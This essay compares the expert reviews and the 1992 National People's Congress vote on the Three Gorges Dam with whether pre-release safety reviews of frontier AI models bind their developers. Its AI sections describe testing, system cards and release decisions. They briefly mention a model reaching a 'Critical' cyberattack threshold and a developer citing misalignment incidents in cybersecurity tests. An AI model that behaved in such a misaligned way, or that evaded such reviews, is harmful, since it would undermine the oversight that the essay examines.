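# The 1992 Three Gorges Dam vote and whether safety reviews of frontier AI bind developers

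## Advice and decisions in a safety review

The Three Gorges Dam is a hydroelectric dam on the Yangtze River in Hubei province, central China. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, approved its construction on 3 April 1992, although experts from an official advisory body had recommended delay. Almost a third of the delegates abstained or voted against the dam, but construction went ahead. Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* (1995) describes this display of dissent as unprecedented in the NPC.

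The vote raises the general question of what obliges a decision-maker to listen when reviewers advise delay. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now face that question with each new model. Company staff and outside organisations test the model for dangers, and usually somebody else decides whether to release it. Some reviewers can stop a release and others can only advise on it, but outsiders can't easily tell them apart because they all run tests and write reports.

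### The dam and the two Chinese assemblies

Supporters wanted the dam for flood control, electricity and shipping. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it could save tens of thousands of lives by holding back the Yangtze's floods. The government promised 17,680 megawatts of hydroelectric power, according to *China Parliament to Back Controversial Dam Project*, published in The Christian Science Monitor on the day of the vote. Guo's *Things you may not know about the history of the Three Gorges* (2012) recounts that the government of Chongqing, an industrial city hundreds of kilometres upstream, lobbied for a higher reservoir because deeper water would let 10,000-tonne vessels reach the city. More than 1.1 million people would have to move to make room for the reservoir.

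On paper, the National People's Congress (NPC) had full power to reject the dam. Its *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) defines the NPC as the highest organ of state power, which approves the national economic plan and adopts proposals by majority vote. The dam came before the delegates as an addition to such a plan, the ten-year development programme for 1991 to 2000.

In practice, the Communist Party takes the major decisions before the NPC's nearly 3,000 delegates arrive for their annual session of about two weeks. The political scientist Tony Saich (2015), in *The National People's Congress*, concludes that the NPC remains largely a rubber stamp, though it can occasionally slow things down. A property law expected to pass in 2006, for example, did not pass until 2007.

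The advisory body was the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Its members come from the Communist Party, eight smaller parties that do not act as an opposition, ethnic minorities, and fields such as science, medicine and the arts. Its national committee had about 2,100 members in 2025, according to China's State Council, the central government. The CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024) says that members discuss major policies before decisions and during implementation, and may offer comments, criticisms and suggestions. They have no legislative power, as Carbon Brief's *Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* notes. Under the Party's leadership, the CPPCC is meant to discuss policy, the NPC to vote and the government to carry out the decision, according to a description in the University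 of Minnesota Human Rights Library.

Some of this advice was specific and technical. China Daily's *Several proposals on the Three Gorges Dam* (2020) includes a proposal that 102 members submitted sometime between 1983 and 1992. They wanted the country to first build other power stations, with a combined capacity of 21,000 to 27,000 megawatts, and to put reservoirs on the Yangtze's tributaries and upper reaches. They also argued that engineers had to deal with the effect of sediment on shipping and the danger of landslides around the reservoir before work on the main dam began. The members had no vote on what would be built or in what order.

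The dam had two sets of expert reviews, and they disagreed. A Consultative Conference group concluded after a 38-day field trip that the dam should not go ahead in the short term, as Shi and Ji recount in *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)* (1994). The official assessment, for which the water ministry assembled more than 400 experts in 14 groups, favoured building it soon.

Both reviews were advisory, including the favourable one. In about 1989, 游, the head of the assessment's economics group, argued in a Chinese journal article, *兴建三峡工程是必要的、经济的、可能的*, that the dam was necessary, economical and possible. The journal's editors added a note saying that it was still up to the decision-makers, after hearing all sides, to decide whether to build early, late or not at all.

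### How a frontier AI model reaches the public

Developers first train an AI model by using a very large number of chips to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. At this point only the company's own researchers can use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research. It treats use by OpenAI's own employees as a separate stage, with closer monitoring and tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

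Testing before release covers both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Many of the tests check whether a model has reached a threshold in the company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework, Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards for release.

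Private organisations and government institutes that did not build the model do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first of these outside testers to work in a secure environment on the company's premises.

The developer then writes up the results, often in a public document called a system card. These documents can contain quite frank judgements. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, their developer, Anthropic, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. Somebody still has to turn such a judgement into a recommendation to release, to wait, or to release with limits. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group does this.

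The next step is the release decision, which determines whether the model becomes available to users outside the company that built it. Whoever makes this decision has more options than yes and no. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

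A company may use a model internally for some time before deciding whether to release it to outside users. A review that covers only the release decision comes too late to affect that internal use.

After release the company watches for misuse and unexpected behaviour, and it can restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended both of these models in June 2026 after an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcement of 30 June that the department had lifted the controls. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* puts at three weeks after the suspension. A suspension like this works when customers reach the model through computers that the developer or its partners control. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.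 Building a dam is closer to publishing weights, because engineers who later change their minds cannot bring back the towns flooded by the reservoir.

### Degrees of force

The force of a review is what the decision-maker must do with its conclusion. Suppose a company tests a new model, and the model breaks into 6 of 40 simulated hospital networks without human help. The reviewers recommend delaying the release for three months while engineers build a safeguard, but the chief executive wants to release the model tomorrow.

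A safety review is weakest when the decision-maker may ignore its advice. The chief executive can read a report that advises against releasing a model and release it anyway, without breaking a rule or owing anyone an explanation. The advice may still have an effect if the chief executive respects the reviewers or fears that they will resign, but no rule guarantees this.

Under a duty to answer in public, the chief executive may still release the model in the morning, but the company must publish the recommendation and a written reply explaining why 6 break-ins out of 40 are acceptable. Customers, journalists and perhaps one day a court can then hold the company to its reasons. China's constitution imposes a similar duty on the State Council and its ministries, which must answer formal inquiries from NPC deputies. The article does not mention publication, though, and these bodies can answer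 a deputy without changing their plans. In both of these arrangements the review is advisory, so the decision-maker may lawfully ignore its conclusion.

Conditional approval lets the company go ahead only if it meets stated requirements, either at the start or at later stages. Here the reviewers might allow the release once the new safeguard has cut the break-ins to at most 1 in 40, and require another test three months later, with withdrawal if the number has risen. The reviewers keep most of the power to refuse if they run the repeat test themselves, but if the company runs it, the condition may amount to little more than advice.

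In 1992 the delegates resolved that research on the dam's potential problems "shall continue", as quoted in Probe International's *The Resolution on the Construction of the Three Gorges Project* (1994). They named no result that construction had to wait for, and they left the timing to the State Council. The resolution therefore set no requirement that the builders could fail to meet, although its wording reads a little like a condition.

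A veto is the strongest form. If the reviewers withhold their consent, the chief executive may not release the model until they change their minds or a higher authority overrules them. A review is binding if the decision-maker may not go ahead without the reviewers' consent.

A reviewer's formal power can differ greatly from its power in practice. The National People's Congress could have rejected the dam, but its members seldom refuse what the Party has already settled. The source of a rule also matters, because a company can amend an internal policy that gives its safety staff a veto, but it cannot amend a statute.

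A binding review is not automatically better than an advisory one. Reviewers with a veto can be wrong, and delay also harms people, since those living below an undammed river still face its floods. Someone who answers for the whole outcome may reasonably weigh drawbacks and benefits that a safety panel never had to examine. But the same person often has the most to gain from going ahead, like the chief executive in the invented case, who has a product to sell. An advisory review lets that person decide how much weight to give the warning.

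### Four questions for any review

Dams, reactors, medicines and AI models have very different rules, but one can ask the same four questions about a review of any of them:

1. Who chose the reviewers?
2. Who made the decision?
3. Did the decision-maker have to follow the advice, or at least answer it?
4. Was the advice public?

The choice of reviewers comes first because a decision-maker who picks agreeable experts never has to overrule them. Probe International's *A Directory of the Sessions (Enlarged) of the Leading Group* (1994) records that the leading group of the dam's official assessment consisted of the water ministry's own minister, vice-ministers and senior engineers. The ministry wanted the dam. Its experts could still have been right about concrete or sediment, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement from people the ministry did not help choose.

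Identifying who decided can be difficult because the body that votes or signs may only be confirming a choice that others made earlier. The written rules determine whether the decision-maker must follow or answer the advice, and the degrees of force apply directly to those rules. A useful check is whether they include a clause specifying what happens when the reviewers object. If they don't, the review is probably advisory, whatever its title.

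Publicity matters most when advice isn't binding, because a decision-maker can ignore a secret warning without consequence. But publicity can be partial. Critics of the dam did get into print, but the water ministry could review news reports about the project and reject critical ones, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. For AI models, the terms of agreements between developers and testers determine whether anyone outside the company learns that an assessor objected, and whether they learn it before or after the release. OpenAI's protocols for its four embedded assessors, for example, cover both dispute resolution and publication.

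## The expert reviews of the Three Gorges Dam, 1985 to 1991

### The 38-day field trip

The State Council approved the Three Gorges Dam in principle in 1984, and construction was due to begin in 1986. Sun Yueqi, a mining specialist who chaired the CPPCC's economic group, had invited an American dam expert to study the same project decades earlier. In 1985, at the age of 92, he travelled along the Yangtze for 38 days by boat and bus with seven other experts. The trip led the group to advise delaying the dam.

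Sun gave the date in an interview printed as Zhang's *Equal Treatment for Different Opinions and Perspectives* (1994). Ryder and Barber's *Damming the Three Gorges* puts the trip in 1986. Sun's date is more likely, because the CIA's *China*, a memorandum from October 1986, describes a speech against the dam in March of that year and mentions a critical CPPCC review that was already finished by then.

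Most of the English-language record of these reviews, including Sun's interview, comes from Probe International, a Toronto environmental group that campaigned against the dam. Probe filed complaints of negligence against the Canadian engineers who studied the project, and it helped bring a case against the Chinese and Canadian governments before a water tribunal in Amsterdam. Readers can check its account against Chinese technical journals of the period, which published both supporters and critics.

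Sun's group visited eight cities that the dam would affect and held more than 40 open meetings with officials, scholars and local CPPCC members. According to Ryder and Barber, the group put the main investment at over $21 billion, three times the official estimate. This was also higher than the Chinese and foreign estimates that the CIA had collected, which ranged from $10 billion to $16 billion.

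The group concluded that the dam would not solve flooding downstream and would make it worse upstream. Sun argued that a dam at the Three Gorges could hold back only water from upstream, and that several large tributaries join the river further down. He told Zhang that the floods of 1931 and 1954 hit Wuhan and Nanjing, below the dam site, but not Sichuan, above it. In 1981, Sichuan flooded badly but Wuhan did not.

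The group also found the plan for flushing sediment out of the reservoir unconvincing. Sun was thinking of the Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River, where engineers had failed to control the silt and the losses were heavy. The group expected both the silt and the dam itself to obstruct shipping. The planned ship lift, with a capacity of 11,500 tonnes, would exceed any in use abroad.

The group objected to the power station because it would be expensive and slow to build. Sun expected it to produce no electricity for at least ten years, compared with four to eight years for smaller stations on the tributaries. His recent example was Gezhouba, a smaller dam 40 kilometres downstream. Its planners had promised to finish it in five years for 1.35 billion yuan, but it took 18 years and cost 4.8 billion. The group's last finding was a safety warning that the dam and reservoir could set off landslides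 and earthquakes.

The group sent all this to the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. It did not rule out building the dam later.

### Why the dam dropped out of the 1986 plan

In 1986 the NPC called for further deliberation and left the dam out of the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990. Ryder and Barber credit the CPPCC's findings for this decision. The findings probably contributed, but the project was already in trouble inside the government.

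The 1984 plan set the reservoir's normal level at 150 metres above sea level. Lin (2022) shows in a Japanese study of the episode that Chongqing's campaign for 180 metres reopened the question. Two central bodies outside the water ministry, the State Planning Commission and the State Science and Technology Commission, then ran a review with more than 500 experts. In November 1985 the science commission reported that the experts agreed the government should not adopt the 150-metre plan, because at that level the dam could not fully serve flood control, power and shipping together. The experts could not agree on whether the level should be 160, 170 or 180 metres.

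Money was also short. Li Peng, the vice-premier in charge of energy, put the cost at 20 billion yuan for the lower reservoir and 30 billion for the higher one, and questioned whether the country could afford a dam of this size. Lin counts this among the main reasons the plan was withdrawn in 1986. When the legislature acted, the dam's sponsors still had no agreed design or secure budget.

The CIA analysts gave more weight to open criticism. In the March speech, the economist Qian Jiaju had attacked the leadership's habit of approving large projects without a full technical evaluation. In June the State Council put off its decision until late 1987 and created two new supervisory bodies with no one from the water ministry on them. The analysts wrongly concluded that the ministry was losing control of the project, but it went on to run the next study.

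### The official assessment

In 1986 the State Council ordered a new feasibility report. The water minister, Qian Zhengying, was a staunch supporter of the dam, and according to Ryder and Barber she appointed the experts. Xinhua's *Naysayers helped gorges project* (2006) reports that there were 412 of them, led by the engineer Pan Jiazheng. Ryder and Barber also write that the State Planning Commission had overall charge. This is hard to reconcile with a June 1988 proposal by Sun and nine other experts, which asked the government to hand the assessment over to that commission and the science commission. They also wanted banks and outside consultants to take part. Sun told Zhang that "there was no reply at all".

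Their 14 groups covered subjects from earthquakes to the economics of the whole project. Each group wrote a report, and its members signed it. The ministry's leading group then discussed the reports at enlarged meetings and adopted them by majority. The Yangtze Valley Planning Office, an agency under the ministry that had also drawn up the rejected 150-metre plan, compiled them into a single feasibility report. The leading group approved the new report in principle at its tenth enlarged meeting, which ended on 7 March 1989, according to Shi and Ji.

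The report recommended a dam with its crest at 185 metres above sea level and a reservoir water level of 175 metres, with construction to start in 1992.

In the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*, You Jishou (游) gives the fullest account of the economic case. His economics group put the basic cost at 36.1 billion yuan in 1986 prices. It then compared the present value of the costs of starting the dam in 1989, starting it in 2001, and never building it and paying for substitutes to meet the same needs. Present value gives less weight to spending further in the future. The 1989 start was cheapest, by about 7.3 billion yuan against the 2001 start and 11 billion against no dam. Its expected return was 14.5% a year, above the 10% that official rules required.

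You Jishou summed this up by saying that building the dam was better than not building it, and building it early was better than building it late. He cautioned that the 1989 start was only an assumption for the calculation, not a decision, but later supporters tended to leave this out. An examination committee, the Party leadership, the State Council and finally the NPC still had to consider the project.

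### What the supporters argued

The supporters' main concern was floods like those of 1860 and 1870, when enormous volumes of water from the upper river covered the plains of Hubei and Hunan. You Jishou estimated that a repeat of 1870 would do about 35 billion yuan of damage, almost the price of the dam, even without counting the city of Wuhan. The reservoir could cut the peak flow below the dam from 110,000 to 71,500 cubic metres a second, which, together with an existing flood-diversion area, would prevent the worst flooding. He also expected the reservoir to reduce flooding in a year like 1954, though Sun doubted this. He thought no set of reservoirs on the tributaries could do the same, because too much rain falls below them.

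The dam would also produce as much electricity each year as burning 40 million tonnes of coal, and the railways that carried coal from the north were already full. Dams further up the Yangtze were too far from the factories of central and eastern China. You Jishou put the transmission distances at over 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres and claimed that the upstream stations and their power lines would together cost more than the Three Gorges project.

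Another supporter, the engineer Shen Hong, was a specially invited adviser to the assessment's leading group. He addressed the comparison with Sanmenxia in the same journal in 1990. By his figures, the Yellow River carries about 15 parts of sediment in 500 and the Yangtze about 5 in 4,500, so the Yangtze has nearly 30 times less silt for the same amount of water. The operators would let muddy water through in the flood season and store clear water afterwards, a method already in use at Gezhouba. According to models, the reservoir would reach a sediment balance after 80 years with 87% of its flood storage intact.

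Shen also thought the country could afford the dam, which would take about 1.5% of national construction spending over 20 years if that spending stayed at its 1986 level. Some critics put the cost at 100 billion yuan or more by including inflation and interest, but Shen objected that these would raise the cost of every other project too. His objection is fair, but it does not address whether the government could find the cash in a particular year, which worried several of the economists on the assessment.

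### The experts who would not sign

By the usual count, nine of the 412 experts, about 2%, refused to sign their group's report. Three Gorges Probe's *A List of Specialists Whose Views on the Three Gorges Project Differ* (1994) names them and credits the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. Another appendix to the same book, Three Gorges Probe's *A Directory of the Advisors and Experts in Each Experts' Group* (1994), lists 12 people who refused and 13 who signed despite objections. The table follows this directory and omits the groups without recorded dissent.

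| Group | Members | Did not sign | Signed but objected | Recorded grounds or form of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam structures | 30 | 1 | 2 | Air-raid defence; wish to build in two phases; lock design |
| Flood control | 26 | 2 | 1 | Written dissents from all three |
| Sediment | 31 | 0 | 1 | Reservoir level above 160 metres |
| Power systems | 32 | 3 | 0 | Written dissents from all three |
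| Resettlement | 28 | 1 | 1 | Floods and sediment in Sichuan |
| Ecology and environment | 52 | 2 | 3 | More harm than good; soil erosion; effects of resettlement |
| Planning and reservoir level | 38 | 1 | 2 | One written dissent; reservoir level above 160 metres |
| Construction | 23 | 0 | 1 | Reservoir level above 160 metres |
| Overall economics | 56 | 3 | 2 | Affordability, timing and alternatives |

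The "did not sign" column adds up to 13 because Qin Xiudian, a hydropower specialist, withheld his signature in two groups. (One of the lists calls him Tan, another reading of the same surname.) Lin notes that at a planning meeting in May 1985, Qin had been the only person to ask for the dam to be postponed.

Twelve experts, about 3% of the total, did not sign, and the nine on the shorter list are exactly those who also filed a written dissent. The directory records no written dissent from the other three: Chen Zongji, who was worried about air raids; Li Yuguang of the state land administration; and Chen Changdu, a geographer. Adding those who signed but objected gives 25, about 6%.

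Shen Hong's figures support the campaign group's directory on missing signatures, though he had good reason to keep the number low. He printed a table of signatures for all 14 reports and counted 14 missing. His figures match the directory's for every group except resettlement, where he has two missing and the directory has one. The directory's membership figures also hold up. Counting each person once and adding the 16 people who signed the cost-estimate report, a group the directory omits, gives a total of exactly 412.

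The directory is less reliable on people's views. It records Wu Boshan, an adviser to the state construction bank, as calling the project inappropriate because of the state's finances. But in his own statement, printed after You Jishou's article, Wu called the assessment's conclusions objective and correct, and he wanted the dam built early and fast once prices and public finances were stable. He also asked the planners to raise the reserve for unexpected costs on the dam itself from 10% to 20%.

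Most of the dissenters whose statements the journal printed objected to the timing. Guo Laixi, who had begun as an enthusiast and changed his mind during the assessment, titled his "It must be built, but not early". He mainly compared the dam with two others planned further upstream, Xiluodu and Xiangjiaba. Together they would generate 83.9 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, against 84 billion for the Three Gorges. They would displace about 67,000 people instead of 1.12 million, and would cost 16.7 billion yuan, against nearly 30 billion for the power-generating share of the Three Gorges. His colleague He Gegao complained that the economics group had never compared the dam with an all-hydropower alternative like this one. He put Wuhan 1,035 kilometres from the upstream dams and Shanghai 1,700, within reach of the power lines of the day.

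This was probably the critics' best argument on electricity, but it did not address the flood-control argument for the dam. A supporter who worried mainly about a repeat of the 1870 flood could accept all of Guo's figures and still want the dam.

Huang Yuanzhen thought the dam a sound investment but asked how anyone could propose it while the government was cutting construction to fight inflation. Lu Qinkan, from the flood-control group, found that the budget left out later resettlement costs, the cost of moving people displaced by rising sediment, and work on silted harbours. Adding these items and two years of inflation, he put the cost at more than 60 billion yuan instead of 36 billion. He had also asked several times how far silt would raise flood levels upstream, but nobody had worked it out. A proposal for postponement in Probe International's *Dams and Landslides* (1994) likewise calls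 the official sum "woefully inadequate".

The percentages describe opinion among experts whom the ministry had picked. Three Gorges Probe names 28 other specialists who opposed the project and were not part of the assessment, including provincial chief engineers and members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. After discussions with other retired officials of the State Planning Commission, Tian Fang and Lin Fatang wrote in a Chinese technical journal that the dam could wait until after 2000, when the scientific questions might be answered and the country might have the money. Nobody polled Chinese engineers as a whole, so the share who opposed the dam is unknown.

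Sun complained to Zhang that the summaries of the leading group's meetings named the dissenters but left out their arguments. But the written dissents survived as attachments to the group reports, and the journal published extracts from them. Sun also complained that the leading group accepted none of the objections, which seems to be true of its main conclusion.

Pan Jiazheng, who had opposed the dam before he became its chief technical adviser, remembered the reviews differently. In 2006 he told Xinhua that "naysayers contributed significantly". He said that the research became more thorough as the number of opponents grew, and that costs, silt, earthquakes, resettlement and the environment all received closer study as a result. In a 2001 article, Pan and Wang Jiazhu called the assessment the foundation for building the dam. A group of engineers from the Yangtze commission described it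 as unique in Chinese construction for its length, breadth and care. Pan may well be right that criticism improved the engineering, but Sun wanted the critics to have some influence on whether and when to build, and they had very little influence on either.

### The Canadian study

The water ministry also wanted a foreign opinion, partly to attract foreign loans. Between 1986 and 1988, a Canadian consortium of engineering companies and two state-owned power utilities produced a second feasibility study, in 13 volumes. Canada's aid agency paid $14 million for the study, and the World Bank helped supervise it. The consortium found the dam technically, environmentally and economically feasible, and recommended building it.

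The Canadian study recommended a reservoir level of 160 metres, lower than the 175 metres in the Chinese design. By the Canadian estimate, the lower level would displace 727,000 people, while the Chinese design would displace about 1.1 million. Four of the Chinese experts who signed with objections had also asked for a 160-metre limit. Supporters could therefore cite the study to support building a dam, but not to support the 175-metre design that China later approved.

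The ecologist Philip Fearnside (1994) points out in *The Canadian feasibility study of the Three Gorges Dam* that the companies behind the feasibility study hoped for work on the dam. The consortium's lead company estimated that Canadian firms could earn $300 million to $400 million in fees and at least $1 billion from equipment. Officials blacked out passages before releasing the study to protect commercial secrets, and Fearnside treats each deletion as an admission of a conflict of interest.

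Fearnside's evidence about silt at Chongqing is stronger than the evidence of a financial interest, which does not in itself make a calculation wrong. The Chinese planning office had estimated that, even with the 160-metre reservoir, 30 years of sediment would raise the water there by about 4 metres in a five-year flood. It also estimated that a 3-metre rise in the 20-year flood would force about 90,000 people to move. The Canadians reported these figures but left the consequences out of their assessment, arguing that they were part of the dam's operation, not its construction. Lu Qinkan had found a similar omission in the Chinese budget.

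Ryder and Barber add that the Canadians would have left half a million people living in the part of the reservoir area meant to store floodwater. The study's own steering committee noticed serious gaps in 1988 and asked for more work on the environment and resettlement. Canada suspended most of that work after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989.

### Postponement and revival

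By March 1989 two feasibility studies had favoured the dam, but the government had already said it would not build it soon. Vice-Premier Yao Yilin told the CPPCC's standing committee on 23 January that a start within five years was impossible and that there was little point in arguing about it. He said supporters had ample reasons and "those opposed also have their reasons". He repeated the message at a press conference on 3 April, which the People's Daily reported the next day, and added that the government would not submit any large project connected with the dam in the plan for 1991 to 1995.

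Opponents have often taken credit for the postponement, but the state of the economy is a more likely reason for it. Yao announced the postponement in January. On 28 February, a group of journalists and scholars led by Dai Qing launched *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a collection of essays and interviews against the dam. In March, 272 NPC delegates petitioned for delay until the next century, and 300 CPPCC members put forward proposals for further assessment. The book and the petition may have encouraged Yao to repeat the announcement in public, but they came too late to explain why he first made it.

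The postponement was a statement of policy, and no rule stopped the government from changing it. After the crackdown in June the police arrested Dai Qing, who later said her work on the dam was the reason. In October the authorities banned the book. Shi and Ji recount that two members of the assessment's leading group wrote to the Party branch at the State Planning Commission and accused the book's writers of "bourgeois liberalization", a dangerous political charge at the time.

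Li Peng, by then premier, revived the dam proposal in the summer of 1990 at a meeting of 76 experts. Opponents got a third of the speaking time. The State Council then set up a committee under Vice-Premier Zou Jiahua to examine the feasibility report. Yao no longer ruled anything out and spoke of deciding on a date once the committee had finished its examination and the country's economic capacity was clear.

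Journals also began to print Sun and other critics again. This annoyed two elderly leaders, Vice-President Wang Zhen and Wang Renzhong, a vice-chairman of the CPPCC. Early in 1991 they held a meeting of ten experts in Guangdong and declared that construction should start in the second half of 1992, although neither man was in charge of the project.

That summer, floods killed nearly 3,000 people in eastern China, and the government cited them to foreign audiences as proof that the dam was needed. Qian Zhengying, the former water minister, conceded that the dam would have done little or nothing to prevent them, since the water came from other rivers far downstream.

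Zou's committee approved the feasibility report in August 1991 and recommended an early start. If the money arrived in time, preparation could begin in 1993 and full construction in 1996. That was slower than the two Wangs had wanted, and full construction would still have fallen outside Yao's five years. But the government now wanted the decision straight away. Shi and Ji's editors dismiss the committee as a body of supporters whose job was to legitimise the dam. However, two members of its construction group, Zhang Jinsheng and the convener, Weng Changfu, refused to sign the report.

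In December Qu Geping, the head of China's environmental protection agency, told reporters that many experts in his field were "firmly opposed" to the dam and thought the studies inadequate. He did not condemn the project himself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rare Note of Dissent Voiced on China Dam* describes his remarks as a lone note of disapproval amid growing official support.

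## The vote of 3 April 1992

### Approval by the government and the Party

After Zou Jiahua's committee approved the feasibility report in August 1991, supporters of the dam still needed the consent of the State Council, the Party leadership and the NPC. At the end of August, before any of them had consented and seven months before the NPC voted, the official news agency announced that China would go ahead with the dam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Will Tame the Yangtze* (1991).

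According to Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam*, Li Peng chaired the State Council meeting of 17 January 1992 that unanimously agreed to the project in principle. Shi and Ji add that the vice-premiers wanted a single plan covering the dam and several other water projects, including work on the Huai River and Lake Tai. The water ministry showed little interest in the other projects.

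Leaders asked harder questions on 20 and 21 February, at an enlarged meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership group. Li Ruihuan, who was in charge of the media, asked about flood control, resettlement and sediment. Song Ping objected that although the sediment model's general picture was sound, its numbers were not yet reliable. Yang Shangkun, a former soldier, noted that the Academy of Military Sciences opposed launching the project with preparations as they stood. Yao Yilin, who in 1989 had ruled out a start within five years, now agreed to go ahead but asked for flexibility. Jiang Zemin, the Party's general secretary, said the project could start only if there was enough money, urged everyone to end the debate, and warned against putting political labels on opponents.

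Shi and Ji, who opposed the dam, cite no source for what the leaders said in private, so the exact wording is uncertain. If their account is roughly right, several of the leaders understood the objections better than most of the delegates who voted six weeks later.

### The campaign for the dam

Between October 1991 and March 1992, supporters took more than 20 delegations, about 3,500 people in all, to see the Three Gorges. The visitors included 47 governors and other provincial leaders, over 100 journalists, and 25 members of the NPC's Standing Committee, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. Chen Muhua reported to the NPC that her inspection group unanimously found the dam feasible and wanted the State Council to submit it for approval as soon as possible.

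Although the visitors toured many places, they heard few opinions. Wang Ao, a delegate from Sichuan, complained that the NPC's tour sometimes had time for only one 20-minute report on an entire county, and that it heard only from officials. On another tour, a member of the education delegation asked the education minister, Li Tieying, why people could not point out the project's defects. Li replied that only the "June Fourth elites in exile" opposed the project, meaning dissidents who had fled after the Tiananmen protests.

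In late 1991 the government ordered newspapers to fill whole pages with questions and answers about the dam, written by the group setting up the company that would build it. The People's Daily ran front-page articles by prominent supporters, including one by Liu Guoguang, who had previously argued that the economy could not support the project. Li Rui, a former vice-minister and long-standing opponent of the dam, recalled that the campaign presented the NPC's approval as "a mere formality", because the Party's Central Committee had already approved the project. Probe International's *No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness* (2002) reprints his remark.

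Just before the session, Qian Zhengying, the former water minister, argued for the dam in the Central Committee's journal. Jansen (1993), in *Das Sanxia-Staudammprojekt und die Frage der Modernisierung in der Volksrepublik China*, infers from the timing and the choice of journal that the Party wanted delegates to follow her article.

### What the delegates knew

The session opened on 20 March. The water ministry's publishing house gave every delegate a finely printed book about the dam on glossy paper. Huang Shunxing, a delegate originally from Taiwan, said the supporting material weighed several pounds per person. Each delegation received only one set of opposing opinions to share. The experts who came to explain the project to Huang's delegation all worked for the water ministry or its Yangtze planning office.

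Zou Jiahua addressed the session on 21 March. According to Shi and Ji, he defended the 175-metre reservoir but did not compare starting immediately with starting later, or a dam on the main river with dams on its tributaries. The official assessment had covered both comparisons, so Zou left out work that supported his case.

Some critical material got into the meeting. A delegate from Hong Kong brought 200 copies of magazine articles by opponents, and another delegate brought 500 copies of recent issues of a technical journal. Tian Fang, the retired planning official who had argued for waiting until after 2000, tried to hand out three volumes of critical essays he had co-edited. Officials kept him out of the hall and told him his books were "not helpful to the security of the NPC session", as he later recalled in the Human Rights Watch report. Huang photocopied pamphlets for other delegates,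 but discovered that the meeting's rules kept delegates from different regions apart. Anything he wanted to circulate had to go through the secretariat.

Human Rights Watch probably overstates how much the dissenting delegates knew when it concludes that their votes rested on extensive technical information, obtained despite the government's efforts. A few hundred copies could not have reached most of the more than 2,600 people who attended, and many of the delegates whose comments survive complained that they knew too little. Yang Xinren, from Jilin province, said that "no matter how we vote, we vote in blindness". Wu Wenqian, from Zhejiang, pointed out that neither the draft resolution nor the report attached to it mentioned the opposing views. Wei Runshi and two others wanted the dam's opponents to come and speak to them.

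The small Taiwan delegation was better prepared. Fan Zengsheng, who helped run port facilities in Shanghai, warned of more sediment at the river's mouth and longer waits at the ship locks. Liu Caipin criticised the data and the budget. Huang asked why the official cost of 57 billion yuan left out interest, and what the total would be with it. Only the director of the planning office replied to Huang, and he did not answer the questions about money.

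### Huang Shunxing and the microphones

Huang was about 70, had a pacemaker, and had served on the NPC's Standing Committee since 1988. In 1989 he successfully pushed for delegates to be allowed to address the whole assembly. Before then they could speak only in smaller panels. He explained the new procedure in a 1993 interview, *An Interview with Huang Shunxing* (Dai 2011). Delegates who registered in advance were entitled to speak, while those who asked from the floor needed the chairman's permission. Huang registered on 31 March.

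Huang gave the relevant rule as number 54, and Human Rights Watch repeats this. The rules that the National People's Congress (1989) adopted have a chapter on speaking and voting, but China Justice Observer's *Rules of Procedure for the National People's Congress (1989)* lists only 54 articles. The last article of a Chinese law usually sets the date it takes effect, so Huang probably misremembered the number.

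He and several other deputies had also filed a motion asking the government to repeat the feasibility studies and resubmit the dam proposal a year later. The Christian Science Monitor reported on the day of the vote that the presidium, the body that runs the session, had not responded.

On 3 April Huang took a dose of heart medicine just before the assembly turned to the dam, the third item on its agenda. He raised his hand, but the chairman ignored him. He stood up anyway, and a journalist from Taiwan began to shout that there was no sound. Huang later learned that somebody had switched off every microphone in the hall except the chairman's. He walked out, gave the reporters in the lobby the papers he had prepared, and told them he wanted to resign.

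The details come mainly from Huang, and later accounts by Human Rights Watch and Probe International quote the same interview. But the Monitor had already reported deputies' complaints that critics of the dam could not get a chance to speak during the session.

### The count

The delegates voted by electronic machine.

| Choice | Delegates | Share of the 2,608 who registered a choice | Share of the 2,633 present |
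|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1,767 | 67.75% | 67.1% |
| Against | 177 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Abstained | 664 | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| Did not vote | 25 | – | 0.9% |

The commonly cited share in favour, 67.75%, excludes the 25 people who were present but pressed no button. Shi and Ji give 644 abstentions instead of 664, as does Probe International. This must be a misprint, because attendance would then total 2,613, but Jansen puts it at 2,633. The share in favour would also rise to 68.3%.

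China's constitution requires more than half of all deputies to approve a resolution, counting those who are absent. With a full 3,000 deputies, the dam would have needed 1,501 votes. It passed with at least 266 to spare and the support of about 59% of all deputies. Under this rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 300 of the dam's supporters had abstained, the resolution would have failed.

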